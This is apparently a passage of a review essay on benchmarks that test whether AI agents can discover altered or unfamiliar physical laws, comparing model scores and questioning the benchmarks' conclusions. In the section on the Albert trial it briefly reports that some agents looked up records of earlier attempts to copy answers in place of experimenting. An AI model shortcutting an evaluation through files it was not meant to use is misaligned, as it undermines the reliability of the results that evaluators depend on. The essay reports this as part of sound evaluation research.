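The screened force stays within about 1% of the power law with exponent 1.5 at distances between 0.8 and 1.25. An investigator who took a thousand readings in that range, using an instrument with 5% error, could fit an exponent of 1.5 and wrongly conclude that the force follows the power law. At distance 8, the two laws differ by a factor of more than 11. A law is *identifiable* from a set of measurements if no rival law would fit them equally well, and here that depends much more on where the investigator measures than on how often.

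A good check is to calculate the exponent over two different ranges of distance. A true power law has the same exponent everywhere, but the screened force has an exponent of 1.72 between distances 1 and 2 and 2.44 between 2 and 4.

### Laws with a few changes

An earlier benchmark, *Gravity-Bench-v1*, included simulated orbits that depart from real physics. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered laws on a larger scale in *NewtonBench*. They started with 12 real laws, including those of gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, and changed an operation or a number in each formula. In the gravity formula F = G·m₁·m₂ ÷ r², for instance, a change could turn the exponent 2 into 1.5 or add the masses instead of multiplying them. After such changes, the units on the two sides no longer match, so the researchers gave the constant (here G) new units to correct this.

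Easy laws differ from the real law by one or two changes. The researchers made medium laws by adding one or two changes to easy ones, and hard laws by adding one or two more. This gave 108 altered laws, nine for each real one.

Each law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the plainest setting, the agent chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and sees the hidden law's result directly. In the "simple" and "complex" systems, the hidden law is one step in a longer calculation. For example, the agent might see an object's final speed and have to work back to the force using other equations given in the prompt.

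An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever values it gives for the constants. A language model judged this and agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The table shows seven of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the last column, the agents could also write and run Python code.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Hard law in a complex system | All tasks | All tasks, with code |
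|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 40.3% | 5.6% | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 2.8% | 43.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.9% | 23.6% | 0.7% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 13.3% |

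GPT-5 could find unfamiliar laws, identifying 87.5% of the hard ones when each was presented alone. It had much more trouble separating the hidden law from the rest of a complex system. The drop in accuracy also varied with the kind of physics. Average accuracy on heat transfer fell from 68% for the law alone to 3.3% in complex systems, while accuracy on the speed of sound fell only from 60% to 45%.

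The scores don't support very well the idea that models fail by reverting to the real laws. Models did best on the easy laws, which look most like the real ones and so should be the most likely to cause that error. The hard laws are also more complicated formulas, which may fully explain the lower scores on them. A right-or-wrong score can't settle the question because it doesn't show whether a wrong answer was the textbook law. *SciGame* (2026) provides a more direct comparison by putting agents in both a real and a counterfactual world.

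### Noise and code

Zheng and colleagues also added random errors to the readings that GPT-5-mini received. The smallest of four noise levels, 0.0001, lowered its accuracy in finding the right formula by 12% to 16%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1. Its formulas still predicted about as well as before. This looks like an identifiability problem, in which several formulas fit the noisy readings about equally well and the model often picks a wrong one that predicts nearly as well as the right one.

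Code helped the weaker models, which otherwise make arithmetic mistakes, but it lowered the scores of the stronger ones. The drop was only about two points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly more than the variation between runs, but almost ten for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zheng and colleagues think that strong models use code to refine a formula they already have and stop looking for a better one. GPT-5-mini used 68.9% of its code for fitting formulas, compared with 25.9% for GPT-4.1, which mostly did arithmetic. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to use code even once, phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" became rarer in its written reasoning relative to words such as "confirm" and "verify". The researchers caution that this is only a correlation. I also think "verify" is a poor sign of reduced exploration, because exploring well includes checking results.

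### How much the description gives away

A model can also recognise a law from the way a task describes it. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) uses real physics but varies how much of the description an agent sees. Each of its 97 problems comes with a text about the situation, a description of every variable, and ordinary variable names such as m for mass. The agent sees all of this at level 1. Level 2 removes the text, level 3 also removes the variable descriptions, and level 4 also replaces the names with labels like "var_1".

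An agent that reads about a swinging weight and sees variables called "length" and "gravity" can write down the textbook formula for a pendulum without running an experiment. At level 4, it sees only anonymous inputs and an output, so it has to vary the inputs in a limited number of experiments to find the formula. Some problems also include quantities that don't affect the result, which the agent has to rule out.

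The law is the same at every level, so a drop in performance from level 1 to level 4 shows how much a model relied on the description. The design can't show whether a model would give up a familiar law that the data contradict, because the familiar law is always right.

### Twenty-two invented worlds

NewtonBench and PhysGym both tell the agent which quantities it can vary and ask for a formula that connects them. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that this setup leaves out much of the work of discovery, such as noticing that something invisible affects the results. They built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, the force is screened, and in another, it switches between attraction and repulsion over time. Others contain invisible particles, an extra dimension or a constant drift in one direction. They published 11 of the worlds and kept the rest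 private so that developers can't train on them.

Every session opens with the same prompt, which warns that "the laws of physics in this universe may differ from those in our own". The agent then has up to 16 rounds, which work like this:

1. The agent places test particles, choosing their positions, speeds and sometimes their masses or charges, and says when to measure them.
2. The simulator runs the experiment and returns the measurements with some random error.
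3. The agent studies the results. It can propose a law and have a program find the constants that fit the data best.
4. It plans another round or submits its answer, which consists of a short explanation and a Python function that predicts how particles move.

The answer has to pass two tests. The function predicts the paths of particles that the agent has never seen, and its error is

normalised error = mean squared distance from the true positions ÷ variance of the true positions

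Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 1, and passing requires an error below 0.1. Claude Opus 4.6 also grades the explanation against a marking scheme written by experts, and the explanation needs at least 9 points out of 10.

Eleven models tried each world five times. The table leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two gpt-oss models, which never passed a world. The error is a geometric mean over the worlds.

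| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
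| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The best model passed half the worlds, but only when one success in five attempts was enough. A scientist who ran it once would get a full pass about a quarter of the time, and couldn't tell whether that run had passed. But GPT-5.4 passed one world and GPT-5.5 passed eight, so this ability can improve a great deal between one version and the next.

### Predicting without explaining

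GPT-5.5 predicted better than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. On the 11 public worlds, its functions met the prediction standard in 64% of attempts, compared with 45% for Opus. Its explanations often fell short, which Wiemann and colleagues attribute to the model settling on a law early and then adjusting that law's constants.

In the screened world, a model can run many experiments and still infer the wrong law. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in the paper only as an example, concluded that the force falls off as the 1.5 power of distance. It mistook exponential screening for a power law, the same confusion as in the table of forces above, where the screening length was also 2. The judge gave its explanation 3 points out of 10 because it didn't mention that the force fades exponentially, and its predictions also failed.

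A low mark doesn't always mean a wrong law, though. In a world that the researchers call "fractional", Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the test particles almost perfectly. The judge gave it 5 points, saying that it had assumed a standard law and missed the unusual equation behind the force. But the standard force in a two-dimensional world falls as 1 ÷ r, not 1 ÷ r². The equation in question, a fractional Laplacian with exponent α, gives a force that falls as

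1 ÷ r^(3 − 2α)

If α is one half, this is exactly an inverse-square law, and Qwen may have found the right force without knowing its mathematical origin. No experiment on the particles could distinguish the two descriptions. It is hard to say how many other failures are of this kind, but the marking scheme evidently requires answers that the data cannot always support.

The judge also belongs to the same family as the model with the best explanations. This probably matters little, because the judge gave GPT-5.5 higher marks than Opus with 2, 4 or 8 rounds.

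### Choosing where and when to look

To find out whether the agents chose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues ran sessions in which a program placed the particles at random, while the agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves. The open-source models did about equally well either way, so the experiments they chose were apparently no more useful than random ones.

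Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 was well ahead at first, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds. Opus kept improving and overtook it at 16 rounds.

Two attempts by Opus at the same world show how much the choice of measurements matters. The force varies as cos(πt/2), where t is time, so it starts as an attraction, vanishes at t = 1 and becomes an equally strong repulsion at t = 2. In one attempt, Opus noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, measured for much longer and found the cycle. In the other, it guessed from the early motion that the force was a steady 1 ÷ r, then measured over shorter and shorter times. At t = 0.1 the force has changed by only about 1%, so each experiment fit the guess, which Opus submitted in round five with 11 rounds unused. Wason's student made the same mistake by testing 8-10-12 and 14-16-18.

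Noise was less of an obstacle than in NewtonBench. In the world with the constant drift, Opus still explained the physics well when the researchers raised the noise to 50%. It had noticed that two identical experiments gave different results, and planned to repeat runs and average the results. But in the screened world, which has only two particles to observe, the explanations became much worse once the noise passed 20%. The two benchmarks differ in their models and scoring, so this comparison doesn't show that newer models handle noise better in general.

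### What the agents never considered

Both leading models failed every attempt at some worlds with hidden structure. One such world contains 30 fixed particles of three kinds, two that attract with different strengths and one that repels. All ten attempts, five by each model, ended with a law in which every particle pulls equally. Neither model placed a test particle right next to a single fixed one, which would have measured the fixed particle's force directly.

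Another world has 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones. No model proposed invisible particles in any attempt. Opus accounted for the extra force by making the visible particles pull harder, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre. In one attempt, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as its law predicted and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

The prompt had warned the agents that the laws might be different, so they weren't simply assuming ordinary physics. They proposed unusual forces but seem to have been much less ready to question the list of objects they had been given. Because every session included the warning, the experiment can't show whether it made a difference. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has models explore simulated scenes, most of which differ from ordinary physics in one law.

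Wiemann and colleagues then looked for the main cause of each failed prediction on the public worlds, 30 by Opus and 20 by GPT-5.5.

| Main problem | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Ran experiments that couldn't separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Calculated close encounters between particles badly | 2 | 8 |
| Wrote code that didn't match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
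| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored signs of trouble from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |

Fifteen of these 50 failures were errors of execution and are weak evidence of how well the agents understood the physics. They are the ten badly calculated close encounters (eight by GPT-5.5 and two by Opus) and the five mismatched programs by Opus. In the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts identified the force correctly but failed because one test sends a particle straight through the centre, where the calculated force becomes enormous. One of these programs sent the particle far out of the scene. In the screened world, Opus once wrote a function that works only if the source of the force is at the origin, although nothing in its reasoning required that.

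The classification is rough because Opus 4.7 classified the attempts, including its own failures, and had to choose one cause for each even when several contributed.

### Albert and its five worlds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research, ran a trial that covered physics and other fields. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a program that runs a language model in several roles. An Explorer takes the first readings. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. The Technician is told to follow the plan and not invent its own. The Theorist, Director and Technician repeat these steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. A Chronicler summarises the records when they grow too long.

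The five worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a network of causes and effects. Each has around five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth, and between three and six simulated instruments. Each model tried every world three times, and only its best attempt counted. The leading two did as follows:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | All but one | All |
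| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

Scores rose considerably over the six months before the trial, but there were rules in ecology, genetics and physics that no model found. Two models that did about equally well in other fields differed strikingly in chemistry, though with three attempts each, luck may explain part of the gap.

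The scoring doesn't penalize false rules. A model that finds three real rules and adds two false ones gets the same score as one that finds only the three, though a scientist would much prefer the second. ARIA also keeps the rules secret to protect the test, so outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar the rules are.

Separating the planner from the Technician should make it easier to distinguish a bad hypothesis from a badly executed protocol. Rowstron and Chadha say they can often tell the two apart, but they don't report how often each problem occurred.

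In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts and tried to get the answer from those instead of experimenting. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, because they had never properly closed off the files and old results are useful evidence. They now isolate each run.

### Does extra software help?

Rowstron and Chadha tested additions to Albert on a different problem, a simulated alloy with 40 adjustable ingredients. The agent looks for a mixture with the best properties. Its readings are noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. Two GPT and two Gemini models made 50 attempts in each of four versions:

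- The agent uses the instruments directly.
- It can also write and run code.
- It can keep notes on strategy from earlier attempts, but no specific mixtures.
- It has both code and notes.

Surprisingly, the additions did not automatically help much. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models often wrote large search programs that ran out of time or memory, while the GPT models tended to write small scripts that tried variations on the best mixture so far. With both code and notes, GPT-5.4 needed only about 22 experiments.

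This partly agrees with NewtonBench, where code also led strong models to optimise. But finding a good alloy is an optimisation problem, and an agent can solve it without learning why one mixture is better than another. The trial therefore doesn't show whether code or notes would have helped Albert find the missing rules in ecology, genetics and physics.

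## The same law in true and altered form

When an agent fails to find an altered law, its knowledge of the real law may have misled it, or the altered formula may just be hard to find. To separate these explanations, *SciGame* pairs each of 44 laws with an altered version and tests the same nine models on both, with the same inputs and measurement restrictions. The models sometimes choose between two stated laws and sometimes have to find the law without being given candidates, so the experiment also compares validation with discovery.

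### Forty-four pairs

Twenty of the pairs use laws from the history of science, such as Coulomb's law of electric force, Kepler's law of orbital periods and Boyle's law of gases. The other 24 use laws from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. A language model extracted the laws from these papers and another model checked them.

One recent law concerns davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth that changes its crystal structure at a temperature that depends on the pressure. With P in gigapascals and T in kelvin, the law is

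T = 533 + 2.4P

The altered version replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)² ÷ 88. The two versions agree at both ends of the permitted range, 36 and 124 gigapascals, but at 80 gigapascals the true law gives 725 K and the altered one about 672 K.

In the *Identification* setting, the model sees both formulas, combined as

G = (1 − s) · g + s · g′

where g is the true law, g′ is the altered one, and s is a hidden number that is always 0 or 1. For davemaoite, one reading at 80 gigapascals is enough to find s, but a reading at 36 or 124 is useless. In the *Discovery* setting, the model sees a description of the situation but no formula, and has to write its own.

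Each setting has three protocols:

- With no data, the model answers from the description and what it already knows.
- With fixed data, it gets four readings that the researchers chose.
- With self-chosen data, it requests readings one step at a time. Before each one, it has to state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the reading that each predicts. It can submit an answer only when its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a set threshold.

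The readings contain no random error. Each model tried every task three times, which gives 60 attempts at the historical laws and 72 at the recent ones under each condition.

### Two standards of success

A program compares the submitted formula with the hidden law at inputs the model hasn't seen. It expresses each error as a multiple of the permitted error:

e = |predicted value − true value| ÷ (a + λ · |true value|)

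where a and λ set the absolute and relative tolerance. Then

prediction score = 1 ÷ (1 + average e)

A perfect formula scores 1. The score is 0.5 if the average error equals the tolerance and 0.1 if it is nine times the tolerance.

*Weak success* means every error is within the tolerance. *Strict success* also requires the formula to match the hidden expression exactly. A polynomial that closely follows the hidden curve can therefore achieve weak but not strict success.

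### Choosing a law and finding one

When GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, had both formulas and could choose its own readings, its weak success rate on the recent-law tasks was over 95% after a single reading, whether the hidden law was true or altered. Its strict success rate was only 48.6% for true laws and 44.4% for altered ones, even though the exact formula was in the prompt. Some answers seem to have failed the strict standard for reasons other than choosing the wrong law, perhaps because the model rounded a constant or rewrote a long formula.

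With no data, Astra nearly always treated the historical law as the true one, so its weak success was 98.3% when the law was in its true form and 0% when it was altered. With four readings, weak success reached 100% in both cases, so Astra's prior gave way to the data, as a prior should.

The table shows average weak success for the nine models with four fixed readings.

| Laws | Both formulas given | No formula given |
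|---|---|---|
| Historical, true | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| Historical, altered | 64.3% | 13.7% |
| Recent, true | 57.1% | 52.5% |
| Recent, altered | 45.1% | 25.8% |

Taking away the candidate formulas lowered scores by about 6 points on the true historical laws and 51 on the altered ones, although the models had the same number of readings. For a true historical law, a model can supply the missing formula from memory. It can't do that for the recent laws, but many of these are simple. The davemaoite law is a straight line, and in another, a magnetic effect stays constant as a layer gets thinner.

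### Choosing the readings

These are Astra's results in full, with weak success before the slash and strict success after it.

| Laws | Formulas given? | No data | Four fixed readings | Self-chosen readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, true | yes | 98.3% / 78.3% | 100% / 81.7% | 100% / 80.0% |
| Historical, altered | yes | 0% / 0% | 100% / 88.3% | 100% / 85.0% |
| Historical, true | no | 56.7% / 36.7% | 100% / 66.7% | 100% / 63.3% |
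| Historical, altered | no | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 1.7% |
| Recent, true | yes | 25.0% / 8.3% | 77.8% / 38.9% | 97.2% / 48.6% |
| Recent, altered | yes | 8.3% / 0% | 72.2% / 37.5% | 95.8% / 44.4% |
| Recent, true | no | 23.6% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 100% / 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | no | 0% / 0% | 41.7% / 9.7% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

When Astra had no formulas and chose its own readings, its strict success on altered recent laws rose from 7 attempts (9.7%) to 12 (16.7%). Its weak success more than doubled, to 98.6%. Astra could take as many readings as it liked, so this gain comes from having more data as well as from choosing it.

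Some weaker models did worse when they chose their own readings. GPT-5.6 Terra's weak success fell from 30.6% to 5.6% on altered recent laws and from 63.9% to 26.4% on true ones. Poor choices of readings may explain part of the drop, but the rules for experimenting were also demanding, and a model that broke the stopping rule failed even if its formula was good. On true historical laws with both formulas given, Qwen3.6 Plus succeeded in 41.7% of attempts with no data but in only 1.7% when it could experiment. It could already solve many of these tasks without data, so it probably failed to carry out the protocol.

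A judge gave Terra's explanations of the altered recent laws 0.815 out of 1, while Terra's formulas had a prediction score of 0.060. Terra may have identified roughly how the quantities were related without being able to write a formula for them. The judge also scored the last explanation a model wrote, even if the model never submitted a usable answer.

The researchers also compared fixed and self-chosen data on the altered recent laws with a limit of eight readings. Three models had weak success rates of 47.2% to 65.3% with eight fixed readings, but had solved 27.8% to 34.7% of the tasks within eight steps when they chose their own data. Astra had the largest gap, 65.3% against 30.6%. This comparison favours the fixed data, because models given eight fixed readings had to answer at once, while models still experimenting after eight steps were counted as unsuccessful even if they succeeded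 later. Most successes with self-chosen data on altered laws came after 9 to 64 steps.

The extra readings were expensive. Astra's attempts cost an average of $4.47 when it chose its own data and $0.40 when the data was fixed. One attempt took 485 readings.

### Do familiar laws get in the way?

*SciGame* concludes that "rooted priors act as a burden" when models have to learn altered laws. Its main evidence is strict success with four fixed readings and no formulas. No model found the exact form of any altered historical law, whereas the stated average for the true ones is 58.6%. (The results for the nine models actually average 52.4%.)

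That contrast is large, but it could appear even if a model's priors were not a burden. With no data, the models still wrote the exact form of a true historical law in 30.0% of attempts on average, so a good part of the 52.4% comes from recall. Astra's prediction score was also higher on the true historical laws with no readings (0.639) than on the altered ones with four readings (0.444). This shows that familiar laws help when they are right. It does not show that they are a burden, which would mean that they make a model worse at finding the altered law than it would be without them.

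Four readings may also be too few to determine an altered law. The period of a pendulum could in principle depend on its length L, its mass m and the angle θ from which it starts. If the investigator assumes only that each has some power, the formula is

period = c · Lᵃ · mᵇ · θᵈ

which has four unknown numbers. Four well-chosen readings would fix all four and leave none to check the result. Someone who recognises the pendulum already knows that a is one half and that b and d are zero, and needs just one reading to find c.

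The altered pendulum law doesn't have this simple form. The researchers list three changes to it: the period now depends on mass, a further distortion has an exponent of 1.20, and length and mass interact. They apparently combined all three, since each law has only one altered version. Such exponents resemble the alterations made by Zheng and colleagues, whose agents could choose their own inputs. The altered recent laws usually have one or two changes, which might be why models sometimes found their exact form.

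If the reported cutoffs are right, models can't have memorised either version of the recent laws. With four fixed readings, average strict success was still about twice as high for the true recent laws (17.0%) as for the altered ones (8.6%). Memory of the true law can't easily explain that gap, but it can be explained by alterations making the formulas more complicated, as when the straight line for davemaoite becomes a curve. General expectations about physics may also have helped with the true laws, since Astra predicted 23.6% of them within tolerance before it saw any data.

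Astra's results when it chose its own readings weaken the claim further. It predicted 95.0% of the altered historical laws and 98.6% of the altered recent ones within tolerance, so its priors did not stop it from learning how these worlds behave. It seldom recovered the exact expression, but that was also true of the unaltered recent laws, where it predicted 100% within tolerance (weak success) and recovered the exact expression for 19.4% (strict success). The researchers observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials where a physicist would look for a mechanism. The hidden test inputs lie within the permitted range, so a polynomial that fits well there passes the weak standard even if its predictions would be badly wrong outside that range.

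The best evidence that familiarity can be a burden comes from weaker models in the Identification setting, where recall shouldn't matter because both formulas are in the prompt. With four readings, GPT-5.6 Luna had 95.0% weak success when the true historical law was in force and 45.0% when the altered one was. For recent laws, the figures were 55.6% and 36.1%. Across Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, K2-Horizon and Qwen3.7 Plus, the gap between true and altered laws was 38 to 50 points for historical laws and 11 to 25 for recent ones. A bias toward familiar laws would produce this pattern. However, the altered historical formulas also have more parts to copy and calculate, and the four strongest models had almost no gap on historical laws.

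The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers were the true law. The researchers could easily count them, because they confirmed that the true law fails on every altered world. They could also hide the variable names, as Chen and colleagues did with real laws. If models then found the altered laws more often, the familiar description would be hurting their performance.

### Altered laws from published research

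A larger experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a dataset and at least one published formula. In the "real" version, a model gets the data and tries to find a formula that predicts new data better than the best published one. In the "parallel" version, it gets no data and instead runs experiments on a simulator that follows an altered law. For example, the simulator might add a term to a published formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake.

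The parallel version provides much more data than four readings. A model can make up to ten requests, each for many inputs, and measure roughly as many different inputs as the original training data contained. The readings include noise, which the researchers based on the scatter in the real data and reduced when it would have hidden too much of the law.

To measure familiarity, Huang and colleagues asked each of 14 models to write each problem's published formula five times without seeing any data. They counted a model as recalling a formula if at least three of its attempts had the right form. All 14 models recalled the formulas for 11 problems, and no model recalled the formulas for another 46. For the parallel version of each problem, a language model compared each answer with the altered law.

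| Familiarity of the published formula | Found at least the published form | Found the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| All models recalled it | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model recalled it | 61% | 12–13% |

On average, models found the whole altered law as often when they knew the original well as when they didn't, which suggests that familiarity isn't a serious burden. But knowing the published form also gives a model a head start, which could be hiding some harm. Among attempts that got at least as far as the published form, about 14% found the rest of the altered law when the formula was familiar, compared with about 20% when it wasn't. Models may be more inclined to stop once they reach a formula they recognise. The difference is small, though, and the models that worked out an unfamiliar formula may have been more capable.

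For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the whole altered law. The standard wording of the prompt may have encouraged them to stop at the familiar law, because it asks for a "physically reasonable" formula and gives no general warning that the published law has changed. The *SciGame* prompt, by contrast, includes a warning that the world "may differ from familiar laws".

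Results on the real data are similarly ambiguous. Models beat the best published formula on 12% of the problems where every model recalled that formula and on 36% of those where none did. When models recalled the formula, they often submitted one that performed only as well. For instance, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for gravity at the Earth's surface and tied with it. But some formulas are famous because they fit so well, so they leave little room for improvement.

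Results varied far more between models than between levels of familiarity. GPT-6 found the whole altered law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose formulas no model recalled, while GPT-4o mini never found one. GPT-6's rates are higher than Astra's strict success rate on altered laws, at least partly because the judge accepted any algebraically equivalent formula and didn't require exact constants. The judge's five-level marks matched those of human experts in 66.7% of cases and were within one level in 98.5%, so its distinction between a complete law and a nearly complete one is somewhat unreliable.

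Two attempts by GPT-5.5 show how a model can find or miss an altered law when it has plenty of data. One task concerned how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths. The model tried several standard formulas, saw that even the best left errors, and added a term that grows with the square of the wavelength. The errors nearly vanished, and the resulting formula was exactly the hidden law.

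The other task concerned the carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, where the hidden law was an exponential curve:

CO₂ = A + B · e^(k(t − t₀))

with t as the year. GPT-5.5 ran seven rounds of experiments and fitted a curve of this kind, then submitted a quadratic instead. Over 68 years the two are hard to tell apart, and the quadratic tracked the readings well. But the prompt had told the model to recover the simulator's mechanism and not to optimise its predictions. GPT-5.5 had already fitted the right kind of formula and chose the wrong one to submit.

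## Experimenting without being told what to look for

The agents in the altered worlds described so far had a question to answer, and DiscoverPhysics warned its agents in every session that the laws might be unusual. Scientists sometimes start without a question or a warning, and have to notice that something is odd before they can ask why.

### A room and no question

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* introduces LongChang, a simulated room with balls, boxes and coloured floor tiles. The model's instruction is "Explore freely and report what you learn." Nothing tells it that the physics might have changed. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. Here are some of them:

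| Scene | Altered law |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red balls attract each other, more strongly when they are close |
| 3 | An object four times as heavy falls with half the acceleration |
| 4 | Gravity rises and falls by up to 30% in a six-second cycle |
| 12 | Two balls swap colours when they touch |
| 13 | Every third contact between the red and blue balls throws both upwards |
| 15 | A force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses it for ten seconds |

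On each turn the model writes a note and takes one action. It can push or throw an object, pick it up, move it, release it, wait, or mark a spot on the floor. The simulator then returns the objects' positions over time. The model has up to 100 turns and can stop at any time.

It can also build instruments by specifying their parts, joints and springs. Another model checks that the design is physically valid, and the simulator installs it in the room. One such instrument was a pendulum whose angle shows whether gravity is tilted.

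At the end, the model writes a report that cites the turns supporting each conclusion. It may include only interpretations that it already wrote in its notes, so it can't think up a law afterwards and claim to have tested it. GPT-6.1-Sol then judges the report by two tests:

- The law is correct, including which objects it affects, what triggers it and any constants the model could have measured.
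- The recorded experiments support every claim in the report, at the level of certainty the report expresses.

A report counts as a discovery only if it passes both. The published percentages correspond to 42 runs per model, three in each altered scene. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Law correct | Evidence adequate | Both | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
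| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

Astra made seven discoveries and the other 11 models made none. But Astra named the right law in eight runs and Opus did in seven, so nearly all of the difference between Astra and Opus comes from the evidence test. A single unsupported claim fails the test. A model that explores for longer and claims more therefore has more chances to fail, and Opus used over twice as many turns as Astra.

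The judge is an OpenAI model, as are Astra and Luna, the two models with the highest evidence scores. That may be a coincidence, but the researchers used no human annotation, so nobody has checked the judge's verdicts against those of experts. It's hard to say how much of Opus's 0% is due to bad experiments and how much is due to the judge.

The first test is strict as well. In one run of Scene 2, Astra showed that the red balls it tested attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it affects other red balls. The judge accepted Astra's evidence but didn't accept its law. A physicist would probably call this an incomplete discovery, but in LongChang it counts as no discovery. The models also didn't know they were expected to find a complete law. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after 11 turns on average, which is poor science but doesn't break an instruction to explore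 freely.

### The ball that started moving again

Two explorations of Scene 15 show how a model can follow up a surprise or pass over it. Both began with the same arrangement of objects and the same prompt.

Astra was planning to make two balls collide. While it held the blue ball, the red one started to move by itself. Astra postponed the collision and measured how long the red ball took to start moving again after a push. Then it pushed the blue ball to see whether that also reset the delay. It did, so Astra concluded that pushing or throwing an object pauses the force on the red ball for ten seconds.

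Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with the tests it had planned. Following a plan closely is a strength in most of the experiments in this report, but here it left the most important observation unexplained. A good experimenter would finish the planned tests and also record that a ball had moved on its own.

When several explanations fit an oddity, a system needs a test that can tell them apart. In Scene 12, Astra saw a red and a blue ball change colours when they collided, and change back when they collided again. The balls might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour independently. Another red–blue collision would look the same either way, so Astra made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if balls swap colours, but turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which fit the swapping explanation. Wason's more successful students chose tests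 in the same way.

### Hints, time and instruments

The researchers then changed Astra's conditions. In one version, they told it that the room might or might not contain rules beyond ordinary physics, and asked it to identify and verify any it found. They also gave it a clue for each scene. The table gives numbers of runs, converted from percentages.

| Condition | Discoveries in 42 runs | Average turns |
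|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 7 | 39 |
| Research task and a clue | 12 | 31 |
| No instruments allowed | 2 | 39 |
| Limit of 500 turns | 6 | 41 |

With guidance, the discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, but a difference of five runs in 42 could be chance. The task, the warning and the clue were given together, so it's impossible to tell which of them, if any, helped. Even with a clue, Astra missed the complete law in 29 runs, so noticing that something is odd can't be its only difficulty.

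The same caution applies to the instruments, because the comparison measures the effect of being allowed to build them, not the effect of the instruments themselves. Astra built a working instrument in only 11 of its 45 runs (including the ordinary scene). In Scene 15, it built a weighing platform, found that the red ball drifted off it, and added walls.

A larger turn limit didn't help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions unresolved.

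A model that suspected altered physics everywhere would sometimes be right, so the ordinary scene is an important control. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it, or 36.1%, for claiming a false anomaly or explaining ordinary physics without enough support. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so it may have started faster on the grey tile. The judge rejected all three reports from each of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but none from Astra, Opus and three other models. Each model had only three runs, so these differences are only a rough guide.

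### Games without instructions

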